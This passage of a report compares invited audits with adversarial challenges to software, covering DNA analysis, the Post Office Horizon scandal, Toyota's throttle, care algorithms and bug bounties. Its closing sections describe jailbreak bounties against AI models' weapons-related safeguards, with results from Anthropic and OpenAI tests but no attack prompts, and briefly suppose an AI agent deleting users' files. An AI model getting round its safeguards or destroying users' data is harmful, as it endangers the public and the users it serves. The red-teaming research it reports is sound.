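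Herskovic's case shows how this might work. The sneaker had been on a roof for up to six days, the swab held 97.9 picograms of DNA, and he belonged to a close-knit Hasidic community whose members probably share more DNA than strangers do. Abebe and colleagues suggest test sets based on each of these facts, with a wrong-inclusion rate of at most 10% as one possible passing mark. The numbers below are invented.

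| Test set | Cases | Wrong inclusions | Rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six days outdoors | 200 | 10 | 5% | Pass |
| 95 to 105 picograms | 250 | 11 | 4.4% | Pass |
| Both of these | 40 | 9 | 22.5% | Fail |
| Hasidic contributors from Williamsburg | 0 | n/a | n/a | Fail |

If these sets came from a study of 1,000 mixtures with 20 wrong inclusions, the published error rate would be 2%. The program does reasonably well with samples that are weathered or small, but badly with samples that are both. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since a program with a true error rate of 10% would make nine or more mistakes in 40 cases less than 2% of the time.

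The last row fails because there is nothing to test. Under the framework, a program fails whenever there are too few cases to measure its performance with confidence. Even if the program makes no mistakes, it takes at least 29 cases to rule out a 10% error rate at the usual 95% confidence level. This puts the burden of collecting data on whoever wants to use the program, which seems right for evidence that can send someone to prison. The rule also means that a defendant with an unusual enough combination of features could make any program fail.

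A determined lawyer could also make a sound program fail by trying enough test sets. Scientists have identified more than 20 factors that affect DNA software, which gives at least 190 pairs to test. If a sound program had a 3% chance of failing each set by bad luck, it would have a 95% chance of failing at least one of 100 unrelated sets. To guard against this, the defense could name its sets before seeing any results, or the prosecution could rerun a failed set with new samples.

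Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that a defense could choose test cases it knows the program will get wrong. Courts can exclude irrelevant evidence, which limits this tactic, but the framework does not settle how a court should rule when the prosecution objects to the defense's choices.

Cost is probably the larger obstacle. The US Supreme Court has recognized a right to a state-funded psychiatric expert for poor defendants facing the death penalty, but it is unclear how far any such right extends to software experts. Many of the people who know a program best work for its vendor, which sells mainly to police and prosecutors. Some vendors also refuse licenses to academics who want to test their products.

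Abebe and colleagues suggest that scientists write standard affidavits about known problems and build testing tools that any defense lawyer could use, so that the work need not be repeated for each case. They also want public money for technical staff inside defender offices, like those the Legal Aid Society already has in New York. They also support neutral oversight bodies, but think defenders are better placed to stress-test software because their job is to challenge the prosecution's evidence. The FST case fits this view, although the commission never had the chance to examine the revised program.

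### A federal rule for machine evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods and sufficient data. It is less clear what standard applies when someone presents a program's output without an expert, for example through an officer who ran the program but can't explain the result. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same standard.

The judiciary published a draft rule for comment in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported mixed responses. Many commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad, and some saw no problem that needed a rule yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that prosecutors were already using AI evidence without experts. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now.

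It also prepared a narrower draft that covered only artificial intelligence. Under that draft, the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The other side would be entitled to reasonable notice.

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The project may be abandoned before then, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking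 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

Rule 707 would have done little for the defendants in the FST cases. Most of the cases were in state courts, where federal evidence rules do not apply, and prosecutors usually presented FST results through an analyst from the lab. Neither version of the rule gives the defense a right to see the code or run the program. The notice requirement would give defense lawyers who could afford an expert more time to find one.

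## Software reviewed by invited experts and later by claimants' experts

The panel that approved FST and the defense experts who criticized its code examined different versions of the program. In a better comparison, invited reviewers and challengers would examine much the same system, as happened with the British Post Office's accounting software and Toyota's electronic throttle. Both cases involve conventional software, not AI. Lawsuits over automated decisions about care involve systems closer to AI, but they are weaker comparisons because those systems had received little earlier review.

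### The reviewers the Post Office invited

From 2000, subpostmasters, who ran local Post Office branches, kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu operated. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted hundreds of them. Many subpostmasters blamed the software for the shortfalls.

In July 2012, at the request of Members of Parliament, the Post Office appointed Second Sight, a small firm of investigators. It promised the firm unrestricted access to its documents, including legally privileged ones, and no limits on the scope of the investigation.

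Second Sight's *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system* (2013) covered the first year. The firm had taken on 47 cases and had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. It reported two defects that had affected 76 branches, both of which the Post Office had told it about. Fujitsu had found one through its own monitoring. The other was discovered only when it recurred after a year and a subpostmaster reported a shortfall. By then, some branches had apparently been asked to make good the wrong amounts.

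The investigators had trouble getting records. The Post Office kept no central file on each case and deleted many documents after seven years. Its answers often described how its controls were supposed to work, not what had happened in the branch.

Whether a subpostmaster was charged for a loss could depend on which records someone checked. In October 2012, a customer at a branch in Lepton had trouble paying a £76.09 phone bill during a connection failure. The Post Office charged the subpostmaster that amount because its management data indicated that he had reversed the payment. He denied it and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, then checked the audit data, a complete record of activity on the system, and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed anything.

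Second Sight examined the incident and concluded that Horizon had operated as designed but had not given the subpostmaster timely, complete information. Peter Fraser, the judge in the later lawsuit, pointed out in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that the Post Office routinely relied on management data that could be wrong, and that it would have kept the money if this subpostmaster had simply paid.

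By 2015 Second Sight had 150 applications from subpostmasters and was more critical. Second Sight (2015) reported that the Post Office had withheld most of its legal files on prosecutions, nearly all the 2008 emails it had requested from staff at a Fujitsu office, and detailed records of unmatched transactions. The investigators still thought that mistakes at the counter caused most branch losses, though better design might have prevented many of them. But they also concluded that Fujitsu or the Post Office could alter branch records without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied.

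The Post Office ended Second Sight's contract on March 10, 2015, the day before the firm was due to circulate a draft. It gave the firm a month to finish, with about 20 cases still open.

The Post Office had meanwhile hired the accounting firm Deloitte. According to *Project Zebra* (2024), an internal Post Office paper that a public inquiry later released, the terms followed directions from the Post Office's lawyers. A Deloitte witness told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the firm did only a desktop review of checks that other advisers had already done. This means Deloitte read documents and did not test Horizon.

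Deloitte, an invited reviewer, noticed in Fujitsu's technical documents that someone could add transactions to a branch's accounts centrally, without the subpostmaster accepting them. Its draft report, *Horizon* (2014), was strictly confidential and for the Post Office's use alone. The finding supported one of the subpostmasters' main suspicions almost a year before Second Sight published that suspicion as an opinion, but the subpostmasters could not use it because they did not know about it.

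### The error log

More than 500 current and former subpostmasters sued in *Bates v Post Office*, which began in 2016. Their lawyers asked for Fujitsu's "known error log" by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were not relevant. They later acknowledged that the log existed but still called it irrelevant. In 2017 the Post Office argued that it did not control the log and that, as far as it knew, nothing in the log could affect branch accounts. Its barrister called the log "a complete red herring" and gave the example of a printer that worked only if kicked.

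The Post Office was repeating what Fujitsu had told it, and Fraser found that almost none of it was accurate. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu gave it a right to the log. But its barrister also suggested the compromise that broke the deadlock, letting both sides' technical experts inspect the log.

Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, read the error log at Fujitsu's premises and noticed references to a second set of records, called PEAKs, in which Fujitsu staff described their work on individual problems. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 PEAKs in September 2018, two weeks before the experts' first reports were due. It produced about 5,000 more entries from the error log in October 2019, after the trial had ended, and neither expert studied them.

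The records often described problems bluntly. In 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks.

The two experts drew up a table of 29 alleged bugs. The judgment's technical appendix, High Court of Justice (2019), found that 25 of them were bugs that could affect branch accounts, and that 22 did have a lasting effect on accounts. By the end of the trial, the Post Office accepted that 21 of the 29 existed.

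These totals are approximate. One of the 25 could be counted as six bugs and another as two, which would bring the total to about 30. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), a list that accompanied the judgment, also records no effect on branch accounts for one of the 22. Fraser thought a single total was not much help. He was similarly cautious about Coyne's estimate that Horizon had at most about 40 bugs, because Coyne had extrapolated across three versions of the system.

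The two sides also disagreed about when similar errors should count as one problem. In 2000, a discrepancy of £6,343.07 in one branch's accounts inexplicably doubled to £12,686.14. Fujitsu and Post Office documents recorded other doublings over the next 18 years. The Post Office said these were separate problems with separate causes. Fraser replied that this made no difference to the claimants' case, because they argued that Horizon had many bugs with similar effects.

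The dates in Fraser's list allow a rough check on the earlier review. Of the 25 bugs, 23 had appeared by July 2013, when Second Sight reported that it had found no system-wide problem.

Fraser concluded that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that the reliability of its successor was questionable. Both experts agreed that the version introduced in 2017 was much better. Fraser did not decide whether a bug had caused any particular subpostmaster's loss.

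### How the judge treated the opposing experts

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, started with Horizon's overall design and asked how often its safeguards should fail, while Coyne started with the error records and traced what had gone wrong. He and his team examined about 7,500 records, nearly ten times as many as Worden.

Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence on every major point. He found that Worden's statistical argument that bugs could not explain the claimants' losses rested on invalid assumptions and had no value as evidence. Worden had also tended not to count a bug's effect if the Post Office later corrected the branch's accounts, even if that took months. He had relied on information from Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer, without always saying so.

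Fraser criticised Worden most harshly over remote access. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he had altered branch accounts without subpostmasters knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses first denied that this was possible, then admitted it shortly before the trial. Worden had sided with Fujitsu's original account and would not change his conclusion even after Fujitsu did. Fraser called this a "particularly egregious failure" of impartiality.

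The Post Office accused Coyne of bias too, and cited a Scottish case in which a judge had found his evidence selective. Fraser read that judgment but did not see the same faults in Coyne's work on Horizon. Coyne had agreed in a joint statement that as many as 29 bugs might have had lasting effects, but under questioning he had to revise the number, first down to 13 and then up to 21.

Worden's evidence is nevertheless some of the most useful for distinguishing the effect of an expert's motive from the effect of access to records. He worked for the side that wanted Horizon to look reliable, yet he accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects. He also discovered some that the Post Office and Fujitsu had either not known about or not admitted. An expert who could read the error records did not have to work for the subpostmasters to find bugs.

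The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of that. Judges began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

Many Toyotas built in the 2000s had no cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and software controlled how far the throttle opened. After many reports of cars speeding up on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause.

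NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the study, which they published in February 2011. They tested cars and analyzed more than 280,000 lines of source code. They found "tin whiskers", tiny metal growths that can cause short circuits, in some pedal sensors, but they found no electronic fault that explained the reports of dangerous acceleration.

The report said that failing to find proof of an electronic cause did not show that one was impossible. It also described two hypothetical ways the throttle might open without leaving an error code: a pair of sensor faults, or a software failure in the main processor that the backup system did not catch. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further when he announced the results and said there was no electronic cause, "period".

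In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. When *Bookout v. Toyota* went to trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs' main software witness was Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in software built into machines. His team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months in a secure room.

Barr testified that the code was badly structured and that the main processor could run out of memory and overwrite its own data. A single corrupted bit could stop "Task X", the name used at trial for a program that controlled the throttle and ran several of the safety checks. If it stopped while the throttle was open, the throttle could stay open. The team had shown this in test cars by stopping the task.

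This closely resembles NASA's second hypothetical failure, so Barr's team started with an idea that NASA's engineers had to work out for themselves. His team also had better information. According to Barr, NASA believed the processor's memory could detect and correct corrupted data, but the 2005 Camry had no such protection. He also said his team had obtained the backup chip's code, which NASA had not examined.

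The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and Toyota soon entered talks to settle hundreds of similar claims.

People still dispute whether the software caused the crash. Barr could not say which fault had occurred, and he testified that this kind of failure might leave no trace. Toyota argued that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had made a car accelerate this way without first introducing a fault. The regulator examined crash recorders from other Toyotas, and most showed that the driver had not braked. But Bookout's car had left long skid marks, and her lawyers said these showed that she had been trying to stop.

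The probability that software caused a sudden acceleration depends heavily on how common software failures are relative to pedal mistakes, and nobody has measured that ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that pedal mistakes cause 100 sudden accelerations for each one caused by software, and that long skid marks are 20 times as likely in a software case as in a pedal case. If there are long skid marks, the odds of a software cause are then 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%. If pedal mistakes were only ten times as common as software failures, the same skid marks would raise the probability to 67%, which is above the 50% threshold for a civil jury.

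NASA and Barr were also answering different questions, so both could be right. NASA looked for a fault that would explain the reported events, while Barr asked whether the software was defective and could have caused this crash.

### Home-care hours and Medicaid budgets

Before Ethel Jacobs's lawyers challenged the Arkansas home-care algorithm, its inventor and other researchers had published studies of the method, which sorts people into groups with similar care needs. Those studies could not reveal that Arkansas's software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, because the mistakes were in the vendor's version. The lawsuit exposed the mistake in Jacobs's case by making the inventor, rather than a hostile expert, look closely at her individual result.

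Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. After many budgets fell in 2011, the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a judge ordered it to. The plaintiffs' experts then learned that the state had discarded about two thirds of the historical records it had started with, because they were incomplete or implausible. The experts also found statistical errors in the formula.

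In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the tool produced arbitrary results and violated the participants' right to due process. The ACLU's published account mentions no independent check of the tool before the lawsuit. If there was none, the challengers found flaws in a tool nobody else had checked, which doesn't show that they searched better than an invited auditor would have.

### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

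A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth may eventually provide evidence about a newer kind of system. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after they leave the hospital. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and cut off care. Cen and colleagues list the case as one in which the company disputes how much the AI system influenced the decisions.

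The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90% of appeals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals would show errors in only about 0.18% of denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the remaining denials could be much lower than 90%. The plaintiffs need the company's records to determine that rate.

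The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth over AI coverage denials have been getting documents from the company slowly. In September 2025 a magistrate judge refused UnitedHealth's request to change the schedule and split discovery into stages, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (2025). On March 9, 2026, she granted at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

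UnitedHealth then said it could not meet the March 30 deadline because some of the records went back nearly nine years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the plaintiffs did not oppose a delay, provided they also got more time. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later gave them until September 14 to submit expert declarations supporting a class action. In August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

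No court has yet ruled on how accurate nH Predict is, and the case could end without such a ruling. The main remaining claims are about whether UnitedHealth broke its promises to policyholders about who would make coverage decisions. The accuracy of the predictions would not necessarily decide those claims.

### Comparing the reviews

This table sets the reviews side by side.

| Reviewer | Who chose them | Access | Duration | Verified flaws |
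| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second Sight (Horizon) | Post Office, at MPs' request | Case files and interviews, with many documents withheld | 2 years 9 months | 2 bugs, both disclosed by the Post Office, plus remote access, confirmed later |
| Deloitte (Horizon) | Post Office | Documents only | About 6 weeks to first draft | Remote access, kept confidential |
| Coyne (Horizon) | Subpostmasters | Fujitsu's error records | About 13 months with the records | 25 bugs, some of them found by Worden |
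| Worden (Horizon) | Post Office | Fujitsu's error records and a Fujitsu engineer | About the same as Coyne | Accepted at least 12 bugs with lasting effects |
| NASA (Toyota) | US regulator | Source code and cars | About 10 months | Tin whiskers, but no software cause |
| Barr (Toyota) | Crash victims | Source code, including the backup chip's | About 18 months | No specific fault confirmed by a neutral expert |
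| Legal Aid of Arkansas | Home-care clients | State's records and witnesses | Error found within a year | Mishandling of diabetes and cerebral palsy |
| ACLU's experts (Idaho) | Medicaid clients | Formula and data, by court order | Lawsuit lasted 4 years to the ruling | Unreliable data and statistical errors |

The challengers appear to have done far better than Second Sight on Horizon, finding 25 bugs against 2. They had less time than Second Sight, but they had access to the error log, which explains much of the gap. The Post Office is very unlikely to have shown Second Sight this log, because it later said that the log was not under its control. Worden's results suggest that almost any competent expert with the log would have found bugs.

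Second Sight was also motivated. It asked for sensitive records, complained publicly when it did not get them, and lost its contract. However, it had no power to make the Post Office keep its promises. The claimants faced similar resistance, but they could ask a judge to intervene.

Motive probably still mattered. The claimants had a strong reason to keep asking for the log after several refusals. Coyne also read far more of the records than Worden did, but we can't tell how much of that was due to motive, because the two experts also used different methods and Worden did not think he needed more documents.

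The later reviewers also knew more when they started. Second Sight began with 47 cases, while Coyne had hundreds of claimants, a former Fujitsu engineer's testimony and Second Sight's reports. The claimants' lawyers cited Second Sight when they requested internal documents about a Horizon bug. Barr likewise built on NASA's work. The invited reviewers should therefore get some of the credit for what the challengers found.

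Spending is harder to compare because the budgets of most of these reviews are not public. But the subpostmasters' £46 million in costs covered far more than one expert's time, including years of argument over documents. Without that argument, Coyne would have had little to read. If the Post Office had given Second Sight the same records in 2013, much of that spending might have been unnecessary.

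The experts' findings are also hard to verify, especially in the Toyota case. Cen and colleagues found that when courts forced companies to disclose evidence that revealed clear flaws, the cases often settled. Judges then rarely rule on whether the experts were right. Horizon is unusual because Fraser examined the alleged bugs one by one.

The biggest problem with comparing such pairs of reviews is that the comparison can leave out the auditors' successes. If an invited auditor finds a serious fault and the company fixes it, there may be nothing left to sue over, so no second review takes place. Suppose that 100 systems each have one serious fault, that auditors catch 70 of them in time, and that lawsuits later expose 10 of the other 30. A study of only the systems that ended up in court would show that challengers found all 10 faults and auditors found none, even though auditors had found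 seven times as many faults as challengers across all 100 systems.

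## Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Bounties avoid part of this selection problem because outsiders and the developer's own staff search the same software over the same period, whether or not anyone sues. Netscape, which made an early web browser, launched a bounty in 1995. Several AI companies now run them, but the best data still come from conventional software.

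### From the rules to the reward

The developer publishes rules on which products people may test, which flaws count and how much it pays for each kind. Participants, usually called hunters, send in reports. The developer's engineers then *triage* the reports, which means checking whether each flaw is real, how serious it is and whether they already knew about it.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's bug bounty program, which paid 632 hunters from 68 countries in 2023. Google's rules list only maximum rewards. Its reviewers set the actual amount, based partly on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. Most reports do not lead Google to record a bug.

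When several hunters report the same flaw, usually only the first gets paid. Hunters normally give the developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and some programs forbid publishing at all.

Bounty hunting is adversarial scrutiny, but few hunters are affected parties. Hunters work for the reward and can switch to another product if it pays better, whereas Ethel Jacobs's lawyers were trying to get her hours of care back. The developer also decides what to pay for. A few companies have offered bounties for evidence of bias, but most programs pay for security holes, so they wouldn't cover an error that miscounts a disabled woman's hours of care.

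### What a larger reward buys

In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the reward for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Bug hunters had the same access as before, so this is unusually direct evidence about motive.

Hunters found six flaws in the most sensitive products in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it. Across all products, the monthly average rose from about 37 to about 50. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the rewards would yield only about 20% more bugs overall, perhaps because hunters were already finding most of the easy ones.

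Experienced hunters seem to have turned to the better-paid flaws, and a few very productive newcomers joined them. Some of the growth may have come from a separate bounty that Google launched for its cloud products that October. The researchers work at Google, which supplied the data. Still, the money appears to have raised the chance that someone would look for flaws, though only for those Google had chosen to reward.

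### Why many searchers help

If each hunter has a probability p of finding a given flaw, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of n hunters finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each bug hunter has an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw. Then 100 hunters have a 63% chance of finding it between them, and 300 have a 95% chance. A group of 36 would do about as well as one expert with a 30% chance.

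The formula exaggerates the benefit of a larger crowd if hunters share the same methods. For example, half of all flaws might be invisible to every method the hunters use, while each hunter has a 2% chance of finding each of the others. The average chance is still 1%, but adding hunters helps much less.

| Hunters | Independent methods | Shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
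| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% |

Adding more hunters cannot raise the last column above 50%. This limit could become a bigger problem as hunters turn to AI tools, because a thousand people running the same model may miss roughly the same flaws.

Duplicate reports also reduce the gain. If 300 independent hunters each have a 1% chance of finding a flaw, about three will find it on average, but only the first gets paid. Each hunter's chance of earning the reward is about 0.3%, and it falls as more hunters join, which gives them more reason to leave.

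*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found signs of this in 35 programs on HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations. Weekly discoveries fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a program receives about a third as many valid reports in its 16th week as in its first, and about a fifth as many after a year. Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the difficulty of finding them, so hunters moved to newer programs. In the simplest version of the analysis, each program that launched in a given month reduced the number of reports to every existing program by about 1.2.

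Maillart and colleagues also found that programs with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds, a slightly more than proportional increase. This compares different programs, and those with more hunters may also have had larger products with more flaws. It therefore doesn't show what would happen if one program doubled its number of hunters.

Bounty hunters tend to move to new programs, which is bad for people who depend on old systems. A bounty on a newly released AI model would probably attract many hunters, but one on benefits software that a state has used for ten years might attract very few, even if thousands of people rely on it.

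### Outsiders and employees on the same browsers

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties on the web browsers Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

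SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports the study's comparison of bug bounties with employees. Chrome's bounty program cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658, while one member of a browser security team would have cost about $500 a day. Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in released versions of Chrome, while its most productive employee found 263.

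That employee was exceptional, so an average one would compare even less well. Bounties are cheap partly because the developer pays nothing for a search that fails. But the figures leave out the staff time spent checking reports and the hunters' unpaid work. The typical recipient in either program had earned a single reward. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) found that 7% of participants in its HackerOne and Facebook data had earned 1,622 bounties, while the other 93% had earned 2,523.

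A developer might still do better by hiring more staff if outsiders only find what employees would have found anyway. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, tested this with 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders filed 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones.

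Outsiders and employees tended to report different flaws. In Chromium, 79% of outsiders' reports concerned versions already in public use, compared with 50% of employees' reports. The flaws also differed in severity, type of error and the part of the browser affected. Both browsers' source code is public, so unequal access can't easily explain these differences. Motive might, but employees may also work on unreleased versions because that is their job. Atefi and colleagues found no sign that either company paid more for flaws in released versions.

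Few flaws had more than one independent finder. In Chromium, a second person reported about 9% of the flaws in released versions and 4% of those in development versions. The figures for Firefox were 9% and 12%. Most of these flaws would probably have stayed hidden for longer if the original finder had not been looking. But the overlap is also low because nobody can rediscover a flaw that the developer has fixed. Second reports were most common in the first few days, which suggests that a few flaws are easy to find and many more are hard.

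Outsiders' reports were also an imperfect guide to which flaws attackers would exploit. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws that attackers had exploited, all affecting released versions. Of those 37, 71% were high severity, compared with 45% of the flaws that outsiders reported. The sample is small, but it suggests that bug hunters don't necessarily look for the flaws that would hurt users most.

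### Bounties on AI models

AI bounties mostly pay for *jailbreaks*, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a whole set of forbidden questions, usually about biological or chemical weapons, so it would be more useful to an attacker than one that works only once.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's first large test of this kind. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for getting a model protected by prototype safeguards to answer ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400), and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

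Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025. Its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. About a year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described further tests of a redesigned system.

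| Anthropic's tests | Hours | Attempts | Serious findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype, invited hunters | about 4,720 | n/a | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | about 3,700 | over 300,000 conversations | 1 universal jailbreak, 3 other full passes |
| Redesigned system | over 1,700 | 198,000 | 1 high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |

The prototype may have been stronger, since it also refused too many harmless requests, but the difference between the first two rows could also be due to chance. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time.

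The figures for the redesigned system also depend on some judgment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that hunters reported their own development time. The researchers counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their messages refused by the safeguards, because others might have been using the free access to the model for some other purpose.

Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four successful entrants in the public test, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. It offered no money at first, then announced prizes on the third day. The first full passes came on the sixth day.

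These tests don't show whether outsiders found anything that internal testing had missed. Before the public test, Anthropic had run 10,000 automated attacks, and 4.4% succeeded, so it already knew that individual jailbreaks could get through. It also warned that the safeguards might not stop every universal jailbreak. In its account of the results, Anthropic doesn't compare the winning entry with what its own staff had found.

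Anthropic's current rules would make such a comparison easier. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each "novel" universal jailbreak, so every full payment should be for a jailbreak the company didn't know about. However, hunters must sign a confidentiality agreement, and only Anthropic can decide to publish what they find.

OpenAI has a similar program for biological risks. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that worked on five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent. Here too, hunters apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.

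OpenAI also runs a safety bounty program, which mainly covers harm caused by AI agents. It had rewarded only six reports in roughly its first year, according to a forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems may be robust, that too few people may know about the program, or that the company may be reluctant to pay.

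The rules may be another reason. OpenAI's announcement required a flaw to recur in at least half of attempts, although the detailed rules leave some room for less reliable flaws with serious effects. A flaw that made an agent delete a user's files in 5% of attempts at a task would fall far below that threshold, but it would affect about 500 of every 10,000 people who tried the task once.

Other developers exclude even more from their bug bounties. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities*, shows that Google's program excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security problems, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had no bounty for model flaws.

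### The cost of false reports

Anyone can submit a report to an open bounty, and AI has made it very easy to write a plausible one. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says that the company had seen a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Google had warned in March about reports of trivial bugs and of bugs that an AI model had made up. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the submissions had overwhelmed Google's reviewers. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, had already split its bounty into a public and a private program in July.

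A flood of reports like this can reduce the number of flaws a developer confirms, even if it includes more reports of real flaws. In a hypothetical example, reviewers can check 100 reports a month and choose them at random.

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports received | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real flaws among them | 20 | 40 |
| Reports checked | 100 | 100 |
| Real flaws confirmed | 20 | 4 |

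Hunters now submit twice as many real flaws, but reviewers confirm only a fifth as many as before. Developers can't solve this by rejecting every report that an AI model helped produce. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker (2026) reports 126 bugs in five months from an AI agent that two hunters built. Not all companies have pulled back, either. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

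An invitation-only program keeps out most junk submissions, but it also loses some of the variety that makes a crowd useful, and the developer is again choosing its own examiners. Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties involve applications and confidentiality agreements, so they already look much like cooperative audits, except that the examiners get paid for success.

### From found to fixed

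A confirmed flaw can keep causing harm until someone fixes it. In the browser data, the average time from first report to fix was 81 days for released versions of Chromium and 12 days for development versions. For Firefox, it was 74 days for released versions and 103 days for development versions. Times varied widely, and developers fixed about 20% of flaws within five days. More bug hunters would not shorten the wait if the developer has too few engineers to fix the flaws.

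Jailbreaks are harder to fix than most browser bugs because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. After earlier tests revealed weaknesses, Anthropic changed how its safeguards process a conversation. The change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power, so the company had to redesign the system again to bring that down.

OpenAI's safety bounty excludes cases where a model merely produces forbidden content, because it considers them "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". A company may reasonably not want to pay for thousands of reports it can't act on. But it is at least as important for the public to know about flaws the developer can't fix as about those it can fix.

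### Safe harbors for testers

Someone who follows a bounty's rules has the developer's permission to attack its product. People who test a model without permission may be breaking its terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue, as Facebook did with the New York University researchers who studied its advertisements.

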